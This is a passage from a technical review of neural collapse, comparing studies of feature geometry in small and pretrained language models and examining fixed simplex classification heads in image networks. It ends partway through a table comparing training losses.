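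- There should be at most d+1 classes, but the vocabulary of GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and that of Llama 3.1 about 128,000, far more than their feature dimensions.
- Classes should be equally large. In the text that Wu and Papyan used, a token has 16,000 examples on average, with a standard deviation of over 32,000.
- Similar inputs should have the same label. Over half of the sequences in that text begin with "Once upon a time", but only three quarters of these continue with a comma.
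- Training should continue past zero error, but most language models read their training text no more than a few times.

The third condition can rule out collapse at any network size. Suppose two contexts are equally common. After the first, the next word is "cup" 75% of the time and "glass" 25% of the time, and after the second the proportions are reversed. A network always computes the same feature for the same context, so there are only two features, a distance D apart. Each class contains one feature 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time, so its within-class variance is 0.75 × 0.25 × D², or about 0.19D². Each class mean lies D/4 from the midpoint, so the between-class variance is D²/16, or about 0.06D². The trace ratio is therefore 3, wherever the network puts the two features. If the proportions were 95% and 5%, the ratio would be 0.23.

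Long contexts rarely repeat, so most training examples have only one observed next token, as *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) points out. A large enough network could in principle memorise which token followed each context and collapse on its training text, but the next token would still be ambiguous on new text.

### A grid of small models trained on children's stories

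Wu and Papyan trained 30 architectures, combining six widths from 64 to 1,024 with five depths from 1 to 12 layers. The models had between 3.4 million and 205 million parameters, and their feature dimension d equals their width. They trained each architecture for 1, 3 or 10 epochs, with weight decay of 0.0005 or 0.1. The main comparison covers 230 models.

The training text was TinyStories, a set of 2.1 million short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using about 1,500 words a child might know. Its training set has 470 million tokens, 29,233 of them distinct. Wu and Papyan avoided more realistic text because models this small struggled to write coherent sentences after training on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

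Within-class variability fell as the models grew, more with width than with depth. Longer training and stronger weight decay reduced it further. The class means became more equal in length and more evenly spread in direction. The classifier head's predictions also matched the nearest-class-mean rule more often on validation text, though only on roughly 10% to 30% of tokens.

These measures correlated closely with validation loss. The table's first results column gives R² (the share of the variation in validation loss that a measure explains) across models of all sizes. To remove the effect of size, Wu and Papyan also compared 21 copies of a two-layer model of width 768 that differed only in the random order of the training data. The p-value is the share of 10,000 random re-pairings of measures and losses that gave a correlation at least as strong as the observed one.

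| Measure | R², all sizes | R², 21 models of one size | p-value, one size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variability within classes | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.0485 |
| Equal lengths of class means | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.487 |
| Equal angles between class means | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| Uniform spread of class means | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Agreement with the nearest-mean rule | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

R² was bound to fall in the second comparison, because 21 nearly identical models differ little in loss. But it fell much more for variability than for uniform spread or agreement, so the link between variability and loss may mostly reflect size and training time. The p-value for variability is also unconvincing, because Wu and Papyan ran seven such tests, and correcting for that lowers the threshold to about 0.007. They trained the 21 models for only one epoch, and larger models could behave differently.

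### How much of the trend comes from longer features?

Wu and Papyan measured variability with the modified CDNV, which shrinks as features get longer even if no angle changes. Judging by their plots for models trained for ten epochs with the weaker weight decay, the average length of the class means grew by a factor of about 2.7 from the narrowest to the widest models. That growth alone would lower the natural logarithm of the modified CDNV by about two units, and the measured drop was about three.

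Longer features could therefore account for roughly two thirds of the drop. The rest would be a 2.7-fold fall in the standard CDNV. If the trace ratio fell by the same factor from a starting value of 8, the angle between features of the same class would narrow from about 84 to 75 degrees. This estimate is rough because the closest pairs of classes dominate any average CDNV, but it suggests that features of the same class do move closer together, though much less than they appear to in the plots.

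The trend towards equal lengths has the same problem. Wu and Papyan took the logarithm of each class mean's length and divided the standard deviation of these logarithms by their average. Lengthening every feature by the same factor adds a constant to every logarithm, which raises the average and lowers the ratio without making the lengths any more equal. After one epoch, the ratio fell from about 0.12 to 0.08 as the average logarithm rose from about 2 to 3. These figures are consistent with a constant standard deviation of about 0.24.

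The other trends do not depend on length. To measure how evenly the class means spread over the sphere, Wu and Papyan scaled them to length one and took the logarithm of the inverse distance between each pair. This quantity is −0.347 for two perpendicular vectors. Its average moved from about −0.30 towards −0.34 as the models grew, so the typical pair came closer to a right angle. Its relative variation also fell, to about 0.2 in the models with the most evenly spread means.

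Random vectors also become more even as the dimension rises, with a relative variation of about 0.18 at width 64 and 0.045 at width 1,024. In the widest models, the class means varied at least four times as much as random vectors would, and their variation shrank more slowly with width. The class means do become more even in wider models, but the extra dimensions alone could produce this trend.

The results for the angles were less clear. The average cosine between centred class means is not very informative, because centring largely fixes its value. The relative variation of the cosines rose with model size, which Wu and Papyan suggest could mean that overlap becomes concentrated in fewer pairs of tokens. But relative variation is the spread divided by the average, which is close to zero here, so it can also rise because the average shrinks.

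Scaling the features does not change agreement with the nearest-mean rule, but agreement tends to rise with accuracy, and the larger models were more accurate.

The effect of depth is harder to isolate than that of width because batch size changed with depth. Wu and Papyan used batches of 16 sequences for the one-layer models and 4 for the twelve-layer ones, presumably to fit them into memory. The twelve-layer models therefore made about 57,000 updates per epoch, compared with about 14,000 for the one-layer models. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that batch size and weight decay strongly influence the effective rank of language models, and concluded that existing geometric measures mostly reflect training choices rather than performance. At one, four and twelve layers, the batch size was the same for every width, so it does not confound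 the width trends at those depths.

### Where the variance lies in pretrained models

Abrahao applied a unitless measure to 14 pretrained models from three families (GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5), with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. He ran WikiText-103 through each model, took the features from the second-to-last layer, and grouped them by the next token. He then clustered the mean feature vectors of the tokens into ten categories, which partly matched parts of speech.

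The total variance of the features splits exactly into three parts:

Σ n_c σ_c² + Σ n_c ‖μ_c − ν_g‖² + Σ N_g ‖ν_g − μ‖²

Here n_c is the number of times token c comes next, and σ_c² is the average squared distance of its features from their mean μ_c. The category g that contains c has N_g examples with mean ν_g, and μ is the mean over all examples. The first two sums run over tokens and the third over categories.

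1. The first part is the scatter among different contexts that precede the same token.
2. The second is the spread of token means within a category, which Abrahao calls token identity.
3. The third is the spread of the categories.

When each token is treated as a class, only the first part would vanish under neural collapse. The table gives each part as a share of the total. One minus the first share is the between-class share of variance, so the arccosine of that value approximates the angle between two features that precede the same token. The angles are rough because class means in language models differ in length.

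| Model | Context within a token | Token identity | Category | Approximate same-token angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% | 80° |
| Pythia-160M | 79.7% | 9.0% | 11.3% | 78° |
| Pythia-410M | 84.0% | 6.4% | 9.6% | 81° |
| Pythia-1B | 91.4% | 3.9% | 4.7% | 85° |
| Pythia-1.4B | 85.7% | 6.2% | 8.2% | 82° |
| Pythia-2.8B | 83.4% | 7.8% | 8.8% | 80° |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 83° |
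| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% | 85° |
| GPT-2 Medium | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 78° |
| GPT-2 Large | 80.8% | 9.8% | 9.4% | 79° |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% | 72° |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 79.8% | 10.5% | 9.8% | 78° |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80.2% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 79° |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% | 81° |

Context within a token accounts for 79% to 91% of the variance in every model except GPT-2 XL, whose category means lie almost along one line. By this measure, none of the models is close to collapse.

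The category share tended to rise with size in GPT-2 but fall in Pythia and Qwen2.5. Its rank correlation with parameter count was +0.80 across four GPT-2 models, −0.46 across seven Pythia models and −0.50 across three Qwen2.5 models. These families are too small to establish a trend, and the Pythia result could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29).

These figures cover only the 500 or so tokens that appeared at least 50 times as the next token in the validation text. With the larger training text, Abrahao could include about 25,000 tokens, and the shares hardly changed.

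### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ in almost every choice that affects the geometry:

| | Wu and Papyan | Abrahao |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 3.4 to 205 million parameters, trained for the study | 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, already trained |
| Text for measurement | The children's stories the models trained on | Wikipedia articles |
| Tokens | All 29,233, with equal weight | Those with at least 50 examples, weighted by frequency |
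| Layer | Last | One before the last |
| Measure of scatter | CDNV with a further division by squared distance | Share of total variance |
| Effect of size | Scatter falls | No consistent trend |

The largest difference between the studies is probably how they measure collapse. Abrahao's scaling trend disappeared when he replaced the modified CDNV with the standard one. This doesn't show what the standard measure would give for Wu and Papyan's models, because they compared tokens and Abrahao compared categories.

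The size ranges also barely overlap. A model of width 64 has few dimensions in which to separate 29,233 tokens, so widening it may improve separation a lot, while widening a model that is already several hundred dimensions wide may help little. Both findings could then hold within their own ranges.

Training on simple text could also contribute. Wu and Papyan measured scatter on the training text after up to ten passes over it. A larger model can memorise more of that text, which would bring the features that precede each token closer together. Abrahao's models trained on far more varied text and had less chance to memorise the text he used to measure scatter.

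Weighting matters because a common word such as "the" follows many different contexts, so its features may scatter widely. Frequency weighting lets such words dominate the total. Equal weighting gives rare tokens as much influence as common ones, including tokens with a single example, which have zero measured scatter in any model. Equal weighting therefore probably makes Wu and Papyan's models look more collapsed than frequency weighting would.

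Neither study reports the average angle between features that precede the same token, which would be easier to compare across sizes. *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) reports that angles between features reflect how similar the predictions are, while lengths hold information about the context that does not determine the prediction. Variance shares have no units, but they still include differences in length, so some of the scatter that Abrahao measured may come from features that point in similar directions but differ in length.

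### Does the scatter store information?

Abrahao argues that a language model needs the remaining scatter to make its predictions depend on context. He proved a lower limit on the scatter for a category of two tokens, such as "cup" and "glass".

Let u be the difference between the two weight vectors, with length at most R. Given that the next token is one of the two, the model's probability of "cup" is a logistic function of u·h, which rises from 0 to 1 as u·h increases. Call this probability q and its average over contexts q̄. The information I is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from q̄, which measures how much the context changes the model's choice between the two tokens. The proof has three steps:

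1. The divergence is at most (q − q̄)²/(q̄(1 − q̄)). Averaging over contexts gives Var(q) ≥ q̄(1 − q̄)I.
2. The slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4, so Var(q) ≤ Var(u·h)/16.
3. The variance of u·h is at most R² times D, the average squared distance of the features from their mean.

Together, these give

D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R².

In the earlier example, the model's probability of "cup" is 75% after one context and 25% after the other, so q̄ is 0.5 and I is 0.131 nats. The variance of u·h must therefore be at least 0.52. It is actually 1.21, because u·h must be ln 3 ≈ 1.10 in one context and −1.10 in the other.

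This limit does not explain why most of the variance lies within tokens, because D includes the distance between the means of the two tokens. A network that gave all "cup" contexts one feature and all "glass" contexts another would satisfy the limit with no scatter within either token. The limit therefore stops the whole category from collapsing to a point, but it still allows each token to collapse.

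The limit also depends on the length of the head's weights, and doubling that length cuts the required value of D to a quarter. A limit on absolute distances does not determine a share of the variance or an angle, so it gives no direct prediction about larger models.

Abrahao also tested in trained models whether categories with more information have a larger spread of token means. He estimated a category's information as how much the context affects the model's choice among its tokens. The spread tended to increase with information in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of grouping tokens into categories. The rank correlation was between 0.58 and 0.85 where there were more than ten categories. Information estimated from one model also predicted the spread in another, with a median rank correlation of 0.76, so the relationship is not an artefact of measuring both in the same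 model.

The scatter within tokens, which makes up most of the variance, showed no such relationship. Abrahao suggests that this scatter stores context for other parts of the prediction. That is plausible, but these tests do not establish it. He found that, with ten categories, choosing among tokens of the same category accounts for 59% to 64% of the loss, so much of a language model's task is to make fine distinctions that depend on context.

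Abrahao measured the variance of u·h for 286 pairs of tokens, and it exceeded the proof's lower limit in every pair. Since the inequality is a theorem, this mainly confirms that the measurements were sound. The median variance was 21 times the limit, so the limit is far too loose to predict a model's scatter. For categories with more than two tokens, a similar limit is only a conjecture, and he expects it to be 10,000 to 100,000 times weaker for categories of about 500 tokens.

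### Pretraining does not tighten the features steadily

Image classifiers usually collapse further the longer they train, but language models behave differently. Abrahao measured the same three shares at public checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. In the Pythia family, the category share stayed near 3% for the first 16 steps and rose sharply between steps 32 and 64. It peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps, then fell to about 6% between steps 4,000 and 32,000. In four of the six model sizes he compared, it later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8.

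The share of variance within tokens moved in the opposite direction. It fell to 66–68% early on, a same-token angle of about 71 degrees, and later rose above 83%, or about 80 degrees. Features that precede the same token spread apart again while the model's predictions kept improving.

Size had little effect on when this process began, since the category share started to rise in the same interval at every size with enough early checkpoints. The recovery was less consistent. Pythia-1B mostly declined after its peak, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model recovered by a factor of only 1.12. Abrahao excluded Pythia-2.8B because all the checkpoints he had downloaded contained identical weights.

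He then repeated the measurement on OLMo-2, a separate family of open models, using four criteria he had fixed in advance. In the one-billion-parameter model, the category share was 0.2% before training, 20.1% after about a billion tokens and 8.3% after 21 billion. It rose again to 12.4% by 1.3 trillion tokens and ended at 10.8%. The results met three of the criteria and narrowly missed the fourth, which required a large enough early minimum in the CDNV between categories.

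Other measures also change direction during pretraining. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured the effective rank of the features and the rate at which their eigenvalues decay in OLMo and Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, and found three phases. Two models of different sizes may therefore differ at a given step only because they are in different phases.

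### Large models collapse on toy languages

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis studied whether a transformer shows neural collapse when each context has only one possible next token. In the simplest of their three toy languages, each input has an identification number, a shade such as "dark red" and a variant of a shape such as "small circle", and the correct output is the matching colour and shape, "red circle". Two colours and four shapes give eight classes, and there are 800 training examples.

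The researchers trained transformers of several widths and depths and compared the dot products between their features with two ideal patterns. In the first, inputs that share more attributes have more similar features, so a red circle is closer to a red square than to a blue star. In the second, the simplex pattern, only inputs with the same output have similar features.

Early in training, the features matched the first pattern, although the training labels did not indicate that a red circle and a red square have anything in common. Later, the features matched the simplex pattern more closely, especially in larger models. The largest model in this experiment, with eight layers and a width of 64, grouped its features by shared attributes at epoch 30 and had moved towards the simplex by epoch 10,000. Its earlier layers often still showed the grouping by attributes.

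This is the clearest case in which larger transformers end up closer to neural collapse, but it meets all the conditions that training on ordinary text breaks. The language has balanced labels, no ambiguity, and fewer classes than the largest model has feature dimensions, and training ran for thousands of epochs. In Abrahao's checkpoints, which were trained on real text, groups of related tokens also formed early and then weakened, but they partly returned instead of disappearing.

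### Does size change which directions matter for prediction?

A variance share counts every direction in feature space equally, but some directions affect predictions much more than others. Xu's *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (May 2026) tests whether a layer's geometry is organised for prediction. It compares the distances between features with distances along the directions that the head weights most heavily, using random sets of directions as a baseline, and reports that model size has a sharp effect on this relationship.

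Xu applied it to seven Pythia models and three from other families. In models with a width of up to 1,024, the later layers gradually lost this organisation during training, even though the loss kept falling. Models with a width of 2,048 or more kept it. Xu attributed the change to a few dominant directions that moved away from those the head uses and masked the remaining structure. Removing these dominant directions restored the alignment.

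Xu rewrote the paper in November 2026, and the new abstract no longer mentions a difference between small and large models, so the size effect should be treated with caution. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026), the new version, instead examines the directions that the head amplifies least. In ten models, Xu replaced each feature's component along the weakest 5% of directions with its average. Compared with random changes of the same length, this moved the scores less but changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average.

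Much of the difference between the most likely tokens lies along these weak directions. After "She poured the milk into the", both "cup" and "glass" are plausible, and a small change in the gap between their scores can change which one the model predicts. A larger model could therefore separate likely tokens better along a few weak directions while its trace ratio and average angles hardly changed.

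## What does the geometry imply for the final classification weights?

In a fully collapsed classifier, the weight vectors of the final layer, or head, point along the centred class means, and the head picks the class with the nearest mean. Engineers could therefore fix the head before training or calculate it from the class means afterwards. Fixed heads have worked well in image classifiers with balanced classes and enough feature dimensions. Language models have unbalanced classes and too few feature dimensions, and their heads line up poorly with their class means.

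### Why weights and class means align

The alignment follows from the loss of the unconstrained features model, which penalises both the features and the weights. At a minimum, the gradient with respect to every feature is zero. Take an image of class k with feature h, and let pⱼ be the probability that the softmax gives to class j. Setting the gradient to zero gives

Kn·λ_H·h = (1 − pₖ)wₖ − Σ_{j≠k} pⱼwⱼ.

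Two facts about the minimum simplify the right-hand side:

1. All wrong classes have the same probability p, so 1 − pₖ = (K−1)p.
2. The weight vectors add up to zero, so those of the wrong classes add up to −wₖ.

The right-hand side becomes (K−1)p·wₖ + p·wₖ = Kp·wₖ, and therefore

h = (p/(nλ_H))·wₖ.

Each feature is a positive multiple of its own class's weight vector, and the multiple is the same for every image.

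The gradient with respect to the weights gives the same alignment from the other side. Setting it to zero gives

λ_W·wₖ = (1/Kn) Σ (tₖ − pₖ)h,

where the sum runs over all training images and tₖ is 1 for images of class k and 0 for the others. A weight vector is therefore a sum of features in which images of its own class count positively and all others negatively. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, describe the same process in language models: each training example moves the weight vector of the correct next token towards the current feature and the vectors of all other tokens away from it. If the features have collapsed and the wrong classes are equally likely, the sum reduces to

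wₖ = (p/λ_W)(μₖ − μ).

The global mean μ drops out of the weights automatically, so a head can align with the centred class means even when a ReLU keeps every raw feature non-negative.

In the unconstrained features model, μ is zero, and combining the two results gives p = √(nλ_Wλ_H). Zhu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class, with λ_W = 0.01 and λ_H = 0.00001. With these values, each wrong class gets a probability of p = 2.2%, and the correct class gets about 80%. Higher confidence would require longer vectors, which would increase the penalties more than it would reduce the classification loss.

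The penalty on the features is essential because if λ_H were zero, the first equation would require Kp·wₖ = 0, which is impossible with non-zero weights and finite scores. When weight decay applies only to the head, shrinking the weights and lengthening the features by the same factor leaves every score unchanged but lowers the penalty, so the loss can approach zero without neural collapse (*Neural Collapse by Design*, 2026). In an ordinary network, weight decay on the earlier layers limits the length of the features.

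### The nearest-mean rule is also a linear head

Expanding the squared distance ‖h − μₖ‖² shows that the nearest class mean is the one with the largest value of

μₖ·h − ‖μₖ‖²/2.

The nearest-mean rule is a linear head whose weights are the class means and whose biases are −‖μₖ‖²/2. This holds for any features, collapsed or not, so one pass over the training data is enough to build the head.

When the class means are centred and have equal length, the biases are equal and can be dropped, so NC4 follows from NC2 and NC3. If the lengths differ, a head without biases favours the classes with the longest means.

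### A three-class example

Suppose three classes have collapsed to the points (2, 0), (−1, √3) and (−1, −√3), and the weight vectors equal these means. The points are equally long and 120 degrees apart, so they form a simplex in two dimensions. A new feature at (0.5, 1) has scores of 1, 1.23 and −2.23, so the head picks class 2. Its squared distances to the means are 3.25, 2.79 and 9.71, so the nearest-mean rule also picks class 2. Because the means are equally long, the two rules pick the same class for every feature.

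Now suppose the features are scattered, with two per class. The class means are (4, 0), (−2, 2) and (−2, −2). They still add up to zero, but the first is longer than the others. The table compares three rules:

| Feature | True class | Means as weights, no biases | Nearest mean | Head with the smallest weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
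| (−5, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, −2) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| (−5, −2) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The head without biases misclassifies two features because class 1's longer mean inflates its scores. At (1, 2), class 1 scores 4 and class 2 scores 2. The nearest-mean rule adds biases of −8 and −4, making the scores −4 and −2, so it correctly picks class 2.

The last column shows the head with the smallest weights that scores the correct class at least 1 above every other class for each feature. Training a head on these fixed features with very weak weight decay would approach the same decisions. The weight vectors are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a bias of 1 for class 1. This head classifies all six features correctly, but the weight vector of class 1 is zero and the other two are 45 degrees from their class means. The horizontal coordinate does not help because every class has a feature at 1 on that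 axis.

This head agrees with the nearest-mean rule on all the training features but not on every new one. For example, it assigns a feature at (−2, 0.5) to class 1, although the mean of class 2 is closest. Perfect training accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that the head's weights align with the class means or that the head agrees with the nearest-mean rule on new images.

### Fixing the head before training

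If training moves the weights towards a simplex anyway, the head can start as one and stay fixed, leaving the earlier layers to move the features into place. Pernici, Bruni and colleagues (2021), in *Regular Polytope Networks*, tested this with the three regular shapes that exist in every number of dimensions. They had first proposed the idea in *Fix Your Features* (2019), a year before the discovery of neural collapse. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the shapes are:

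- a simplex, which needs 999 dimensions and places every pair of classes 90.06 degrees apart;
- an orthoplex, which consists of opposite pairs, needs 500 dimensions and places the closest classes 90 degrees apart;
- a cube, which needs only 10 dimensions because it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners, but places neighbouring corners just 37 degrees apart.

The table gives ImageNet test accuracy in per cent. The first results column is for an ordinary trainable head on the network's original features, which have 1,408 to 2,048 dimensions.

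| Network | Trainable head, original dimension | Fixed simplex, d = 999 | Fixed orthoplex, d = 500 | Fixed cube, d = 10 | Trainable head, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 74.11 | 74.13 | 73.71 | 63.44 | 68.82 |
| DenseNet169 | 74.01 | 74.03 | 74.20 | 63.63 | 68.03 |
| SeResNeXt50 | 79.95 | 80.25 | 79.95 | 73.58 | 76.66 |
| SkResNeXt50 | 80.09 | 80.17 | 79.66 | 74.80 | 77.49 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 80.57 | 80.61 | 80.07 | 75.62 | 77.42 |

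In every network, the fixed simplex was within 0.3 points of the trainable head, and the orthoplex was within 0.5. Fixed heads also learned faster at first. With SeResNeXt50, the simplex was as accurate after 50 epochs as a trainable head with the same feature dimension was after about 150, although the gap narrowed later.

The fixed cube did worse than a trainable head of the same dimension, but the gap fell from 5.4 points in ResNet50 to 1.8 in EfficientNet-B2. Pernici and his co-authors suggest that more powerful networks are better at fitting their features to a fixed head. Parameter count does not explain this pattern, since EfficientNet-B2 has 9 million parameters and ResNet50 has 26 million. The training recipes also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the architecture.

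### How much memory a fixed head saves

The parameter saving depends on how the fixed head is attached. Pernici and colleagues put a trainable linear layer before it to convert the features to the required dimension. For ResNet50 with a simplex head, this layer has 2,048 × 999 weights, almost as many as the original trainable head, so the total saving is only 0.01%. The orthoplex saves 4% and the cube 8% because their features have fewer dimensions. For EfficientNet-B2, the simplex saves 0.03%, the orthoplex 7.7% and the cube 15.3%.

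Zhu and colleagues avoid the extra layer by placing the simplex in the first K dimensions of the original feature space. The score of class k is then

√(K/(K−1)) · (hₖ − average of the first K entries of h).

The average is the same for every class, so it does not affect the softmax. Apart from a scale factor, which is 1.0005 for ImageNet, the fixed head uses the first K entries of the feature as scores. It needs no weight matrix. By their count, fixing the head on ImageNet would remove 8.0% of the trainable parameters in ResNet50, 11.8% in DenseNet169 and 52.6% in ShuffleNet, a small network designed for mobile devices. They tested accuracy only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the fixed and trainable heads performed equally well.

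The reported 20.7% saving for an 18-layer ResNet comes from reducing the feature dimension from 512 to 10. With ten classes, the head has only 5,120 of the network's about 11 million weights, so holding them fixed saves almost nothing.

### What a fixed head does not control

Fixing the head sets the directions of the classes but does not force the features of each class together. In *Maximally Compact and Separated Features with Regular Polytope Networks* (2019), the same team found that features of MNIST digits followed the fixed directions but remained widely scattered within each class. They then normalised the features and required each one to be closer to its own weight vector than to any other by a fixed angle, called a margin. Designers normally find a good margin by trial and error, but with a fixed head they can set it to the known angle between neighbouring weight vectors. The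 tests used only handwritten digits and letters.

A fixed head can also put similar classes far apart. To test whether this matters, Pernici and his co-authors trained 500 networks with cube heads on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, assigning the classes to corners at random each time. The assignment had little effect on accuracy, but they compared only random assignments, and a better one may exist. On CIFAR-100 with seven-dimensional features, a ResNet50 reached 75.0% with a trainable head and 67.3% with a fixed cube, which suggests that the freedom to choose the directions helped. But in VGG19, both heads reached 65.3%.

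A fixed head can fail if it has too few dimensions. An earlier design by Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry used perpendicular columns of a Hadamard matrix, which contains only 1 and −1. If there are more classes than dimensions, some classes receive the same weight vector and the head cannot tell them apart. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet50 with such a head and two feature dimensions reached only 19.7% accuracy, close to the maximum possible when ten classes share two weight vectors. With ten weight vectors spaced evenly around a circle, it reached 92.8%.

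*Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) adds a fixed simplex head alongside the trainable one to adjust the network's confidence.

### Unequal classes can merge the weights

When some classes have far fewer examples than others, the weights do not approach a simplex. In the equation for wₖ, only images of class k contribute positively, so for a rare class the sum consists mostly of negative contributions from the large classes. These contributions are nearly the same for every rare class, so the weight vectors of rare classes move closer together.

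With the features fixed, all classes without any examples have exactly the same weight vector at the minimum of the loss. Weight decay makes the loss strictly convex in the weights, so it has only one minimum. Swapping the weight vectors of two empty classes does not change the loss, so if the vectors differed, the swap would give a second minimum.

Fang and colleagues named this effect minority collapse in 2021. According to Wu and Papyan, Fang's team found it in a model with two groups containing the same number of classes, one with many examples per class and the other with few.

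A related pattern appears in Gemma 3, a family of open language models from Google with 99 deliberately unused tokens in their vocabulary. *To See the Unseen* (2026) compared the weight vectors of these tokens with those of 100 randomly chosen used tokens. At all four model sizes, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the unused tokens' vectors were more similar to one another than the used tokens' vectors were, and they were most similar in the models with the fewest feature dimensions. This similarity may slow fine-tuning. In an experiment on symbolic reasoning, a model needed about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with unused tokens as symbols, compared with about 500 when the symbols were adjectives or letters.

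Fixing the head as a simplex prevents the weights from merging. In the unconstrained features model, each image's optimal feature then minimises that image's cross-entropy plus the penalty on the feature, regardless of how many images are in its class. Because the simplex is symmetric, this feature is a multiple of the class weight wₖ, with the same length for every class. Wu and Papyan cite earlier research that found collapse under class imbalance with a fixed simplex head.

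In a real network, all classes share the earlier layers, which are trained on fewer images from rare classes. A fixed head therefore doesn't guarantee good features for rare classes, especially on new images. Changing the loss is another option. Li and colleagues report that binary cross-entropy did better than ordinary cross-entropy on datasets where a few classes have most of the images.

Token categories of unequal size also distort the geometry of language models. Abrahao shows that weight decay penalises a category's average weight vector in proportion to the number of different tokens in the category. If nouns have ten times as many tokens as prepositions, weight decay penalises the average noun vector ten times as much as an average preposition vector of the same length. Larger categories should therefore have shorter average vectors, and he found this pattern in the heads of the models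 he tested. Average features showed a similar pattern in all 14 models he measured. These models therefore lack the equal lengths that make a linear head equivalent to the nearest-mean rule.

### Do larger language models align their heads better?

Wu and Papyan measured the cosine between each token's weight vector and its centred class mean. The average cosine barely changed with width, and none of their models came close to alignment. But the cosine varied less across tokens in wider models, a trend Wu and Papyan call uniform duality.

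The narrower variation may simply result from having more dimensions. Cosines between random directions vary less as the width grows, so cosines between unrelated weights and means would show the same trend.

Their comparison of 21 models of the same size also suggests that the uniformity of duality across tokens mostly reflects model size. Among these models, the average cosine explained 32% of the variation in validation loss (p = 0.006), while the cosine's variation across tokens explained almost none (p = 0.98). The pattern reversed across models of different sizes.

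A head calculated from the class means would not fully reproduce the trained head in these models. The trained head and the nearest-mean rule agreed far more often than chance, and more often in larger models, but not on every token. One reason may be that these heads have no biases, so they cannot correct for class means of different lengths as the nearest-mean rule does. The nearest-mean rule also does not account for how common each token is, which a language model needs when the context allows several next tokens.

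The head may also lag behind the features during training. After 1,000 steps, Pythia-1B gave "is" a higher score than "are" after the words "The keys to the cabinet". When He and colleagues applied the fully trained model's head to the same feature, "are" scored higher, so the feature already contained information that the earlier head did not yet use correctly. In the Pythia models, the head changed most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. Alignment measured early in training may therefore depend on how quickly the head learns as well as on the model's size.

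He and colleagues trained three models with 31 million parameters, multiplying the head's learning rate by 0.25, 1 or 4. Heads with higher learning rates developed earlier, but the final loss was nearly the same. This does not show that a fixed head would work, because all three heads still learned. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) instead fixes the vectors that represent input tokens, in a model with about 1.7 billion parameters, and keeps the head trainable.

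Fixing the head could save the largest share of trained parameters in small language models. Gemma 3's table of token vectors has 262,144 rows. In the smallest model, which has 1,152 dimensions, the table holds about 302 million numbers, or roughly 30% of the parameters. In the largest, which has 5,376 dimensions, it holds 1.4 billion, or about 5%. Gemma 3 uses the same table for input and output, so fixing the head would also fix the input vectors. Even the largest model has 49 times as many tokens as dimensions, so the fixed arrangement could not be a simplex. Designers would have to decide which tokens to place close together, which is currently learned from the data.

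## Does a tighter geometry make a larger network more accurate or more reusable?

Larger networks are usually more accurate, and some are also more collapsed, but experiments that change the geometry without changing the network's size give little evidence that collapse improves accuracy. Accuracy on the original classes hardly changes, and tighter features are usually worse for sorting images into new classes. Tighter features may help a network detect images that belong to none of its classes, but researchers disagree about this.

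### What a correlation across sizes can show

Size changes more than a network's geometry. It also changes how many training images the network can fit, for instance, so a correlation across sizes cannot show that collapse causes better accuracy. In Wu and Papyan's language models, the link between within-class variability and validation loss was much weaker among models of the same size than across sizes.

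Higher accuracy can also cause tighter geometry, since it lowers the trace ratio on test images by itself. A better test keeps the architecture fixed and changes the geometry, for example through the loss.

### Nine losses, one architecture

Kornblith and colleagues did this with their 50-layer ResNets, training eight networks with each of the nine losses. They then froze the networks and trained a new linear classifier on the penultimate features for each of eight other datasets, including photographs of food, cars, birds and flowers. In a separate test, they retrained the whole network on each new dataset (fine-tuning). The table shows six of the nine losses, with angles derived from the class-separation index R².

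| Loss | R² | Same-class angle | ImageNet accuracy | Average on new datasets, frozen features | Average on new datasets, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 0.349 | 70° | 77.0% | 76% | 86.2% |
| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 65° | 77.6% | 74% | 86.3% |
| Normalised scores | 0.517 | 59° | 77.8% | 70% | 85.2% |
| Extra weight decay on the head | 0.572 | 55° | 77.7% | 72% | 86.4% |
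| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 50° | 77.9% | 66% | 85.1% |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 32° | 77.2% | 48% | 85.6% |

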